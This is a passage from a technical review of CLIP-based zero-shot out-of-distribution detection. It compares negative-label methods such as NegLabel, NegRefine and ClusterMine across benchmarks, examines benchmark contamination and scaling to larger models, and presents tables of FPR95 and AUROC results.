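| Places | 45.10% | 35.59% | 32.13% |
| Textures | 55.87% | 43.56% | 38.67% |
| Average | 34.69% | 25.40% | 22.37% |

If the subtraction barely affects the ranking, the three-point gain over NegLabel probably comes from the choice of words. The longer list is an unlikely source, because NegLabel's own error rises slightly when its list grows from 10,000 to 20,000 words.

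The paper does not test this. Its appendix contains only the proofs, and its experiments vary the CLIP model, the image resolution, the lexicon and the numerical settings. None of them separates the effects of the two changes, which could be done by pairing the density-selected words with NegLabel's score or NegMining's words with the debiased score.

Word selection would also have to account for why the density rule's FPR95 is 12 points lower than that of random words, even though both methods ignore the ID names. Dense regions of WordNet may happen to contain words that suit these OOD datasets. The code may also differ from the published formula in a way that affects the results.

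The results with other lexicons are inconclusive. With common English words, average FPR95 falls from 48.06% for NegLabel to 42.78%, a larger drop than with WordNet. But the common-word lexicon has only about 17,000 nouns and adjectives, so if the method still keeps 12,000 of them, the density rule discards less than a third. With the part-of-speech list, FPR95 falls from 30.59% to 26.92%.

The gains are consistent across models. FPR95 falls by 3.0 points on CLIP's ViT-B/32, by 1.7 on ViT-L/14 and by 2.0 on ResNet-50. On ImageNet-A, whose photographs are hard to classify, it falls from 43.23% to 38.74%. The method therefore appears to work better than NegLabel on the standard OOD datasets, but there is little evidence that it improves by correcting for words that name an ID class.

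## Images that match both a known class and a negative label

Even a well-chosen negative label can lower the score of an ID image if it also describes the image. *NegRefine* shows two ImageNet photographs that Chen and colleagues' detector wrongly rejected for this reason. The table gives cosine similarities, multiplied by 100.

| Photograph | Best ID names | Best negative labels |
|---|---|---|
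| Bee on a flower | bee 30.2, yellow garden spider 29.1 | tickseed sunflower 31.9, corn marigold 31.2 |
| Leaf-shaped necklace | necklace 28.9, horse chestnut seed 25.8 | pinnate-leaved item 29.1, velvetleaf 28.9 |

*NegRefine*'s word filter keeps "tickseed sunflower" and "pinnate-leaved item", because neither is a proper noun or a subcategory of an ID class. Deleting them would be a mistake, since the detector needs flower names to reject the iNaturalist plants. Like the daisy, the bee photograph probably matches many more negative labels, such as other flower names in WordNet.

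### Two objects or two descriptions

The first photograph shows a bee and a flower, and each label describes one of them, so cropping could separate the two. In the second, both labels describe the same object, a leaf-shaped necklace, so cropping can't help. Chen and colleagues' invented phrases probably make the second kind of collision more common, because they describe properties that ID objects can also have.

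CLIP has difficulty with images of several objects because large objects dominate its image vector. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) rendered images of two objects, one larger than the other, and matched each image to the most similar image of a single object. With ViT-B/32, the match showed the larger object in 86.86% of cases and the smaller one in the rest.

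An object's position in the picture also matters. In an example from *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026), moving a dog from the center of a picture to its edge removed "dog" from the concepts with a high weight in the image vector. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) reports that CLIP barely finds a person when a plane, motorcycle or bus dominates the picture. So a smaller bee, or one near the edge, would probably match "bee" less well, while the flower would still match its own name.

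### When does an image count as ID?

If "bee" is the only ID class, for example, an image could count as ID whenever it contains a bee, or only when a bee is the main subject.

| Photograph | Bee anywhere | Bee as the main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Close-up of a bee on a flower | rejecting it is an error | rejecting it is an error |
| Field of sunflowers with one distant bee | rejecting it is an error | accepting it is an error |
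| Sunflower without insects | accepting it is an error | accepting it is an error |

The rules give different results only for the image of a field with a distant bee. A biologist who wants every sighting of a bee would use the first rule, while someone collecting photos in which a bee is the main subject would use the second.

In *GL-MCM*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) write that how to treat such images depends on the task and the user's needs. They point out that most images in ImageNet's "stretcher" class also show people. A detector that accepted only pictures of a single ID object would reject most of that class.

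People who check test images tend to use the "anywhere" rule. For example, *In or Out?* (2023) counts an OOD test image as a dataset error if it contains an object from an ID class. CLIP's bias toward large, central objects makes detectors more likely to follow the "main subject" rule, so some of their measured errors may be correct under that rule.

### The multi-matching score

*NegRefine* tests labels together to recognize images that match both a known class and a negative label. The idea comes from CLIP's training captions, which often mention several objects or aspects of a picture. The procedure has four steps.

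1. Find the five ID names and the five negative labels most similar to the image.
2. Join every ID name to every negative label with "and", which gives 25 texts such as "bee and tickseed sunflower".
3. Compare the image's similarity to each joint text with its similarity to the negative label alone. If the ID name is also true of the picture, the joint text should fit better.
4. Keep the highest result.

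For an image x, ID name yᵢ, negative label ỹⱼ and joint text tᵢⱼ, the score is

$$S_{\text{MM}}(x) = \max_{i,j} \frac{e^{\cos(x,\,t_{ij})/\tau}}{e^{\cos(x,\,t_{ij})/\tau} + e^{\cos(x,\,\tilde y_j)/\tau}}.$$

At a fixed temperature, each pair's result depends only on how much the joint text raises the similarity. The result is 0.5 if the similarity doesn't change and approaches 1 as the increase gets larger. At the usual temperature of 0.01, the bee's similarity rises from 31.9 to 34.4, which gives 0.92, and the necklace's rises from 29.1 to 34.0, which gives 0.99.

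The final score adds this result to the NegLabel score with a weight of 2:

$$S(x) = S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x) + 2\,S_{\text{MM}}(x).$$

*NegRefine* illustrates the effect with three images that the NegLabel score misclassified, two ID and one OOD. The joint text raised similarity by 6.24 and 4.79 points for the ID images but by only 1.58 for the OOD image. The new score classified all three correctly.

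The threshold that accepts 95% of ID images is 0.91 for the NegLabel score alone and 2.85 for the combined score. The added term contributes at most 2, so an image still needs a NegLabel score of at least 0.85 to be accepted. The term can therefore reverse a rejection only for images with NegLabel scores between 0.85 and 0.91. An image that strongly matches many negative labels is still rejected.

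The multi-matching term can also cause the detector to reject an image. Because the NegLabel score can't exceed 1, the detector rejects any image with a multi-matching score below 0.925, which corresponds to a rise of about 2.5 points from the joint text. The bee's published pair is right at that limit, so the detector could accept the image only if its NegLabel score was almost 1 or another of its 25 pairs produced a larger rise.

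### Results and ablations

The table shows FPR95 on *NegRefine*'s four OOD collections, with ImageNet-1k as the ID classes.

| OOD set | Chen and colleagues' method | With the multi-matching score | With the score and the word filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 1.54% | 1.74% | 1.47% |
| OpenImage-O | 28.94% | 26.23% | 23.85% |
| Clean | 38.75% | 35.26% | 33.18% |
| NINCO | 68.65% | 63.57% | 61.96% |
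| Average | 34.47% | 31.70% | 30.12% |

By itself, the score lowers average FPR95 by 2.77 points, about as much as the word filter does (2.59 points). Together they lower it by 4.35 points, less than the sum, so they partly correct the same errors. The score slightly worsens results on the plants and helps most on NINCO, the hardest collection.

The method needs several candidate labels of each kind. *NegRefine* reports the following results with the word filter on. The filter alone gives 31.88%.

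| Labels of each kind | Joint texts | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 36.86% |
| 2 | 4 | 31.94% |
| 3 | 9 | 30.59% |
| 5 | 25 | 30.12% |
| 20 | 400 | 30.63% |

With a single pair, the score worsens detection overall, possibly because the best-matching ID name is sometimes wrong and a single pair then leaves out the correct one. Taking the average over the 25 pairs instead of the maximum also fails, with an FPR95 of 38.89%, probably because most pairs contain at least one label that doesn't fit the image.

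The upper limit on the score also matters. When the developers added the rise in similarity divided by the temperature, without a limit, FPR95 was 36.35% at a weight of 2 and 37.05% at a weight of 4. An unlimited rise can outweigh the NegLabel score, and these results suggest that it is the weaker of the two signals and is useful only as a limited correction.

The complete method does slightly worse than Chen and colleagues' when the ID list has only ten classes. With ImageNet-10 as the ID classes, FPR95 rises from 3.30% to 3.89% when the OOD images come from 20 other ImageNet classes, and from 1.78% to 2.24% when they come from 99. *NegRefine* says that ten classes are already easy to separate from the outliers, which leaves little room for improvement, but this doesn't explain why the results get worse. The extra term may add noise to a ranking that is already nearly perfect, or the word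 filter may have removed some useful labels. On the much harder task with 99 ID classes and ten OOD classes, FPR95 falls from 44.35% to 40.99%.

### When the joint text misleads

*NegRefine* assumes that adding a wrong ID name to a negative label does not raise the label's similarity to the image. In its own OOD example, however, the similarity rose by 1.58 points. The method can still work if correct names raise similarity more than wrong ones do.

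Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, tested how CLIP responds to wrong additions. They took a short, correct description of a photograph and used "and" to add a second object that was plausible but wrong, in kind or in an attribute such as color. They checked by hand that the additions were wrong. On photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, CLIP gave the correct short text a higher similarity than the longer, false one in only 40.2% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. CLIP scored a correct addition above the short text and a wrong addition below it in only 26.0% of cases.

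*NegRefine* seems especially prone to this problem. It adds the ID names that fit the image best, which for an OOD image are the most plausible wrong names, and then keeps the largest result from 25 pairs. Suppose a photograph shows a wasp on a flower and "wasp" is on neither list. "Bee and tickseed sunflower" may fit the photograph much better than "tickseed sunflower" does, which would make the detector more likely to accept the photograph as ID.

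The risk may be smaller than Kargi and colleagues' figures suggest. They put the wrong object second, whereas *NegRefine* always puts the ID name first, where CLIP may penalize a wrong name more. Abbasi and colleagues found that CLIP's text encoder gives more weight to the first object. With ViT-B/32, the vector of a two-object text was closer to the first object's name in 61.62% of cases. They also asked CLIP to choose between a correct COCO caption and one that named an absent object. It chose correctly in 63.5% of cases when the absent object came first, but in only 26.4% when it came last. The largest object's position in the correct caption also changed, so the absent object's position may not explain the whole difference.

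Making the text longer could also raise similarity by itself. Xu and colleagues' experiments suggest that CLIP gives higher similarity to texts about as detailed as a typical caption, so almost any plausible addition to a bare label might raise its similarity. An equal increase for all images would do little harm because it would not change their ranking by the multi-matching score. The increase becomes a problem if it is larger for some OOD images than for ID images.

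The opposite error is also possible, because adding correct text does not always raise similarity. *HiMo-CLIP* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that such models can give a photograph a lower similarity when its caption becomes more detailed. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) reports that CLIP's text encoders favor early words in long texts. Both papers mainly study long captions, so their results may matter less for two joined labels.

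*NegRefine*'s ablations vary the formula, the weight and the number of labels, but not the wording, so they do not show how much of the rise comes from length or word order. One useful control would be to join each negative label to a random ID name and subtract the resulting rise. Another would be to reverse the order of the two labels.

### Scores from image patches

Miyai and colleagues look for ID objects in parts of the image instead of changing the text. Before CLIP's ViT-B/16 model produces its single image vector, it has a vector for each patch in a 14 × 14 grid. Their method, GL-MCM, compares each of these 196 patch vectors with the ID names. It calculates the MCM score for every patch, keeps the highest, and adds it to the ordinary MCM score:

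$$S_{\text{GL-MCM}} = S_{\text{MCM}} + \lambda\, S_{\text{L-MCM}}.$$

Here S_L-MCM is the highest patch score, and λ sets its weight. A bee that contributes little to the whole-image vector can still dominate one patch. Adjusting λ therefore gives users some control over whether the detector favors images in which the ID object is the main subject (small λ) or images in which it appears anywhere (large λ). In one example, a cradle takes up a small part of one photograph, and a jacamar (a tropical bird) fills most of another. Changing λ from 0.5 to 1 reverses the order of the two images' scores.

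Miyai and colleagues used 0.5 for ImageNet and 1 for two collections in which every ID image also contains OOD objects. The table shows average FPR95.

| ID images | MCM | Patches only | GL-MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 42.74% | 73.59% | 35.25% |
| COCO, mixed objects | 73.96% | 65.30% | 62.21% |
| Pascal VOC, mixed objects | 38.88% | 48.72% | 31.12% |

Patches alone do badly on ImageNet, where one object often covers many patches, so no patch shows all of it. Adding patches to MCM helps on all three, although mixed COCO images remain difficult.

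On *NegRefine*'s four OOD collections, GL-MCM's average FPR95 is 44.46%, against 30.12% for *NegRefine*. GL-MCM uses no negative labels, so this difference is weak evidence about patches. *NegRefine* also reports a more direct comparison, which adds the highest NegLabel score among the patches in place of the multi-matching score. With the same filtered labels, the joint texts gave a higher average AUROC at every weight tested.

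Their first reason is that patches can't help with the necklace, because both labels describe the same object. Their second is that CLIP's training matches captions to the whole-image vector, not to patches. But the joint texts also depend on that vector. If a distant bee barely affects it, adding "bee" to the text is unlikely to help, whereas the patch that contains the bee may still match the label.

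## How the gains hold up on cleaner data and larger models

On the standard ImageNet-1k test, average FPR95 falls from 43.93% with MCM to 25.40% with NegLabel and to below 18% with Chen and colleagues' invented phrases. These results come from a fairly small CLIP model and four OOD collections, three of which contain many images that are not OOD.

### Hidden ID images in the standard test

*In or Out?* reports a manual check of 400 random images from each of 12 common OOD collections. ImageNet-1k classes appeared in 59.5% of the sampled images from Places, 25.6% from Textures and 2.5% from iNaturalist. The check did not cover SUN, but *NegRefine* reports a separate check that found 26.2% there.

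These hidden ID images distort the results because FPR95 counts accepting them as an error. A perfect detector would reject every true OOD image and accept 95% of the hidden ID images, the same rate as for other ID images. The table compares this detector's FPR95 with the published results.

| OOD set | Hidden ID images | Perfect detector | NegLabel | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 2.4% | 1.91% | 1.54% |
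| SUN | 26.2% | 24.9% | 20.53% | 13.82% |
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% | 35.59% | 29.69% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% | 43.56% | 25.78% |
| Average | 28.5% | 27.0% | 25.40% | 17.71% |

On Places, the perfect detector would rank below both NegLabel and Chen and colleagues' method. NegLabel accepts 35.59% of all images, so even if every accepted image were a hidden ID image, it would still reject about 40% of the hidden ID images. By the same calculation, Chen and colleagues' method rejects at least half of them. The 59.5% share of hidden ID images comes from a sample of 400, and its uncertainty of about five points is too small to change this conclusion.

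Many of the hidden ID objects are probably small parts of a larger scene, so some of these rejections are reasonable if only a picture's main subject counts. But someone who wants every picture that contains an ID object should not treat a lower FPR95 on Places as an improvement.

Hidden ID images can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose they make up 60% of a collection. Detector A accepts 10% of the true OOD images and 80% of the hidden ID images, while detector B accepts 20% and 50%. A is better on both kinds of image, yet its measured FPR95 is worse, at 52% against 38% for B.

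Adaloglou and colleagues found such a reversal when they tested six detectors with the large ViT-H model on Places and on NINCOv2, a hand-picked collection with almost no overlap with ImageNet. MCM had the highest AUROC on Places (92.32%) and the lowest on NINCOv2 (92.50%). NegLabel had the lowest on Places (90.08%) but beat MCM on NINCOv2 (93.07%). The collections also differ in subject, so overlap may not be the only cause.

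### Results on cleaner collections

To provide a more reliable test, *In or Out?* introduced NINCO, which has 5,879 images from 64 classes, each image checked by hand. *NegRefine* uses it with three other collections: "Clean", the 2,715 images that passed the audit of the 12 older collections; OpenImage-O, a set of varied photographs in which the audit found only 4.9% hidden ID images; and the iNaturalist plants. The table shows FPR95 with the usual ViT-B/16 model.

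| OOD set | MCM | CLIPN | NegLabel | Chen and colleagues | NegRefine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 32.20% | 19.11% | 1.91% | 1.54% | 1.47% |
| OpenImage-O | 41.03% | 30.36% | 28.62% | 28.94% | 23.85% |
| Clean | 57.79% | 41.56% | 41.22% | 38.75% | 33.18% |
| NINCO | 79.33% | 66.51% | 68.70% | 68.65% | 61.96% |
| Average | 52.59% | 39.39% | 35.11% | 34.47% | 30.12% |

On the cleaner data, NegLabel's advantage over MCM is 17.5 points, compared with 18.5 on the standard test. The plants do not explain this, because without them the advantage is still 13.2 points, compared with 14.6 on the standard test. Hidden ID images are therefore not the main source of NegLabel's gain. However, the developers ran each method's original code, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the negative labels from that of NegLabel's different prompt.

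NegLabel's advantage over CLIPN, which adds a specially trained text encoder to CLIP, comes entirely from the plants. On the other three collections, both methods average about 46%. On NINCO, the hardest collection, CLIPN is slightly better, with an AUROC of 78.72% against NegLabel's 77.30%. This lead is small given that CLIPN's AUROC there has a standard deviation of 1.19 points across three trained versions.

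Chen and colleagues' phrases lower average FPR95 by nearly 8 points on the standard test but by only 0.64 points on the cleaner one. Most of the original gain came from Textures, which the cleaner test does not include as a separate collection. At most about 300 of the images in Clean can come from Textures. If the phrases helped as much on these images as on the full Textures collection, those images would account for about two of the 2.5 points gained on Clean. The phrases bring no gain on OpenImage-O or NINCO.

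*NegRefine* filters the labels and adjusts the score for images that match both kinds of label. These changes improve results on every collection, but the method still accepts more than 60% of the NINCO images.

### Larger versions of CLIP

A larger model might make negative labels more useful because it matches words to images more accurately, or less necessary because it recognizes the known classes more reliably. The table shows average FPR95 on the standard test for several of OpenAI's CLIP models. The results for models other than ViT-B/16 come from *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*.

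| Model | MCM | NegLabel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 55.93% | 30.70% | 25.2 points |
| ViT-B/32 | 49.96% | 27.92% | 22.0 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 43.93% | 25.40% | 18.5 points |
| ViT-L/14 | 44.16% | 24.81% | 19.4 points |

The advantage shrinks between the weaker models but not between ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. All of these results include the hidden ID images.

On *NegRefine*'s cleaner collections, the newer methods benefit more from a larger model than NegLabel does. Moving from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 lowers average FPR95 from 35.11% to 32.57% for NegLabel, from 34.47% to 29.55% for Chen and colleagues' method, and from 30.12% to 24.25% for *NegRefine*. The phrases therefore seem more useful when the model is better at recognizing what they describe. *NegRefine* gives no MCM results for the larger models, so this test does not show whether MCM catches up.

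NegLabel's performance depends on the model's family as well as its size. Jiang and colleagues ran NegLabel with the same settings on image-text models from other developers. Average FPR95 on the standard test was 23.63% with AltCLIP but 39.66% with ALIGN.

### A larger model on which MCM wins

In *ClusterMine*, Adaloglou and colleagues report the strongest evidence against NegLabel. Two of their six OOD collections, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD, come from ImageNet-21K, and Textures43 is a subset of Textures. The table shows AUROC with ViT-H.

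| OOD set | MCM | NegLabel, 10,000 words | NegLabel, 40,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 88.78% | 88.70% | 90.26% |
| ImageNet-O | 91.30% | 85.29% | 90.10% |
| OpenImage-O | 96.64% | 94.61% | 95.79% |
| iNaturalist | 96.62% | 99.40% | 98.64% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 89.65% | 82.72% | 88.40% |
| Textures43 | 91.75% | 85.06% | 90.44% |
| Average | 92.46% | 89.30% | 92.27% |

With its default of 10,000 words, NegLabel does worse than MCM on everything except the plants. With 40,000 words it roughly matches MCM on average.

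Some of the collections are cleaner than others. Adaloglou and colleagues say that NINCO and ImageNet-OOD overlap less with ImageNet-1k because people selected their images carefully, and OpenImage-O and iNaturalist did well in the audit. On these four, NegLabel with its default 10,000 words still scores below MCM, averaging 91.4% against 92.9%. With 40,000 words, it averages 93.3%, slightly above MCM.

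One reason for the result is that MCM improves more than NegLabel with a better model. *NegRefine*'s ViT-B/16 test and the ViT-H test share three collections, so we can roughly compare AUROC across the two tests on those collections.

| OOD set | MCM, ViT-B/16 | MCM, ViT-H | NegLabel, ViT-B/16 | NegLabel, ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 94.59% | 96.62% | 99.49% | 99.40% |
| OpenImage-O | 92.00% | 96.64% | 93.74% | 94.61% |
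| NINCO | 74.34% | 88.78% | 77.30% | 88.70% |
| Average | 86.98% | 94.01% | 90.18% | 94.24% |

NegLabel's average lead falls from 3.2 points to 0.2. This makes sense because MCM needs one ID name to stand out from the others, and a better model confuses similar classes less often. The two tests also use different prompts and settings, so the change of model may not explain the whole drop.

NegLabel's selection rule also seems poorly suited to this larger model. When Adaloglou and colleagues applied the NegLabel formula to the ID names and, apparently, all the remaining WordNet words, average AUROC was 93.08% and FPR95 was 32.00%. This was better than both shorter lists and MCM, whose FPR95 was 35.22%. Negative labels can therefore still help a large model, but discarding the words nearest to the ID names made detection worse here.

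Adaloglou and colleagues report that discarding words also lowers AUROC with the smaller ViT-B, but *NegRefine*'s results show the opposite. On its cleaner collections with ViT-B/16, NegLabel's AUROC was 89.34% with the farthest 15% of the words and 87.76% with all of them. The best list length therefore depends on more than how clean the data is.

The choice of prompts may also explain part of NegLabel's poor result on Textures43. Adaloglou and colleagues average seven prompts, including "a bad photo of the {label}" and "an origami {label}", whereas NegLabel's results on Textures depend heavily on its usual prompt. The lower temperature they used is a less likely cause, because NegLabel with ViT-B/16 did only slightly worse at a tenth of its default temperature.

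The outliers' resemblance to the known classes is a weaker explanation. It might account for NegLabel's losses on ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD, but NegLabel loses almost as much on textures. NegLabel also beats MCM on SSB, where the outliers are also close to the known classes, with an AUROC of 82.80% against 79.69%.

Adaloglou and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence against NegLabel's default settings than against negative labels in general. They also suggest that it is risky to choose a detector for a large model based on results from a small one. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) examines more generally why rankings of zero-shot detectors do not transfer.

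### Finding the known classes from unlabeled images

Adaloglou and colleagues' own method, ClusterMine, finds words for the known classes from unlabeled ID images instead of using the ID class names.

1. It groups the images into 4,000 clusters by visual similarity, using CLIP's image encoder.
2. It matches each image with the closest of about 79,000 WordNet words.
3. It gives each cluster the word that most of its images match. Several clusters can share a word, so this produces about 1,500 different words for ImageNet.
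4. It treats these words as ID names and the rest of the lexicon as negative labels, then applies the NegLabel formula without grouping.

On ViT-H and the same six collections, ClusterMine averages 94.56% AUROC and 25.26% FPR95, better than MCM and both versions of NegLabel. But it needs a large set of ID images, so it is not zero-shot in the usual sense. It suits a user who has many unlabeled images but no reliable list of classes, while NegLabel suits a user who has a reliable list but few images.

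ClusterMine may work well because it prevents many collisions. If most images in a cluster of daisies match "african daisy", that term becomes an ID name, so it can no longer lower their scores as a negative label.

Adaloglou and colleagues expanded the 1,000 ID class names with the 500 WordNet words closest to them in text-embedding space, and average AUROC fell from 93.08% to 92.88%. ClusterMine reached 93.84% with only about 1,000 words. The improvement therefore seems to come from using images to choose the words rather than from treating more words as ID names.

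ClusterMine is less convincing on a small model, ViT-B. It accepts 54.01% of the NINCO images, compared with 68.70% for NegLabel in *NegRefine*'s test, but it also accepts 18.01% of the iNaturalist plants, which NegLabel rejects almost perfectly, and 67.69% of the Textures images. Adaloglou and colleagues report that ClusterMine's average AUROC is consistently higher than NegLabel's and MCM's across 12 sets of model weights.

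### Sketches, cartoons and difficult photographs

NegLabel's advantage over MCM is clearest when the ID images look different from ordinary photographs. The tests use several variants of ImageNet. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings, and ImageNet-R contains cartoons, paintings, toys and other renditions. ImageNet-A contains hard-to-classify photographs, and ImageNetV2 contains newly collected ordinary ones. ImageNet-C adds blur, weather effects and other distortions.

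The table gives average AUROC. Jiang and colleagues tested ViT-B/16 on the four standard OOD collections, and Adaloglou and colleagues tested ViT-H on their six cleaner ones, so only comparisons between methods on the same model are fair.

| ID images | MCM, ViT-B/16 | NegLabel, ViT-B/16 | MCM, ViT-H | NegLabel with 40,000 words, ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 90.82% | 94.21% | 92.46% | 92.27% |
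| ImageNetV2 | 87.43% | 93.08% | 89.31% | 90.49% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 82.26% | 93.59% | 89.13% | 93.06% |
| ImageNet-R | 76.68% | 94.54% | 83.66% | 91.70% |
| ImageNet-A | 72.16% | 87.94% | 72.20% | 84.43% |
| ImageNet-C | not tested | not tested | 76.24% | 86.33% |

With ViT-H, MCM and NegLabel perform almost equally on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but NegLabel leads by 12 points on ImageNet-A and 8 points on ImageNet-R. The larger model thus removes NegLabel's advantage on easy ID images but not on difficult ones. This fits Jiang and colleagues' explanation that confusion between ID classes harms MCM more than NegLabel.

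ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so an OOD image has fewer ID names to match by accident. NegLabel's small gain on ImageNet-R with ViT-B/16 therefore does not show that cartoons are easier than photographs.

The robustness also holds on *NegRefine*'s cleaner OOD collections. With ViT-B/16, NegLabel's average AUROC is 89.33% for ordinary ImageNet photographs, 88.15% for sketches and 83.61% for ImageNet-A. *NegRefine*'s method scores higher on sketches (90.45%) and ImageNet-A (87.56%), but slightly lower than NegLabel on ImageNet-R.

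All these tests change only the ID images. Someone who sorts drawings would also receive drawings of objects outside the ID classes, and the tests do not measure how well a detector would reject those. The tests also set the FPR95 threshold on the altered ID images. A user who sets it on ordinary photographs and then receives sketches could reject far more than 5% of the ID images, even if AUROC stays high.

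### Short lists of known classes

When the ID list is short or covers a narrow subject, both MCM and NegLabel often make so few errors that the comparison is not very informative. The table shows the average FPR95 that Jiang and colleagues reported on the standard OOD collections.

| ID classes | MCM | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|
| Car models | 0.08% | 0.01% |
| Bird species | 7.09% | 0.13% |
| Pet breeds | 1.70% | 0.07% |
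| Dishes | 1.86% | 0.40% |
| ImageNet-10 | 0.33% | 0.24% |
| ImageNet-20 | 2.60% | 2.22% |
| ImageNet-100 | 32.58% | 12.84% |

Negative labels make a substantial difference for birds and the 100 ImageNet classes. For cars, the difference is 0.07 points, or about seven images in 10,000. *NegRefine* and Chen and colleagues' method also get near-perfect scores on the four narrow subjects, so these datasets cannot show which negative-label method is best.

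A harder test uses ImageNet-100 as the ID classes and ImageNet-10 as the OOD classes. Jiang and colleagues report an FPR95 of 60.00% for MCM and 40.20% for NegLabel. Later measurements of NegLabel are worse. Chen and colleagues got 49.40% with its released settings, and *NegRefine* reports 52.89% after removing "race car" from the ID classes because it shared some images with "sports car", an OOD class. Neither group reran MCM, so NegLabel's advantage could be anywhere from about 7 to 20 points.

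Results disagree similarly on a test that uses photographs of birds as ID images and similar backgrounds without birds as OOD images. Jiang and colleagues report an FPR95 of 9.50% for NegLabel and 14.45% for MCM, but *NegRefine* reports 29.16% for NegLabel. Jiang and colleagues had to create their own OOD images because the original paper did not give all the settings, so the two groups may have tested different images.

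The tests on narrow subjects also provide little evidence about specialist use. Their OOD images are mostly plants, scenes and textures, which are easy to tell apart from cars or dishes. None of these comparisons tests the tasks specialists would more often face, such as rejecting a bird species missing from a birdwatcher's list or recognizing an unfamiliar finding in a hospital scan.
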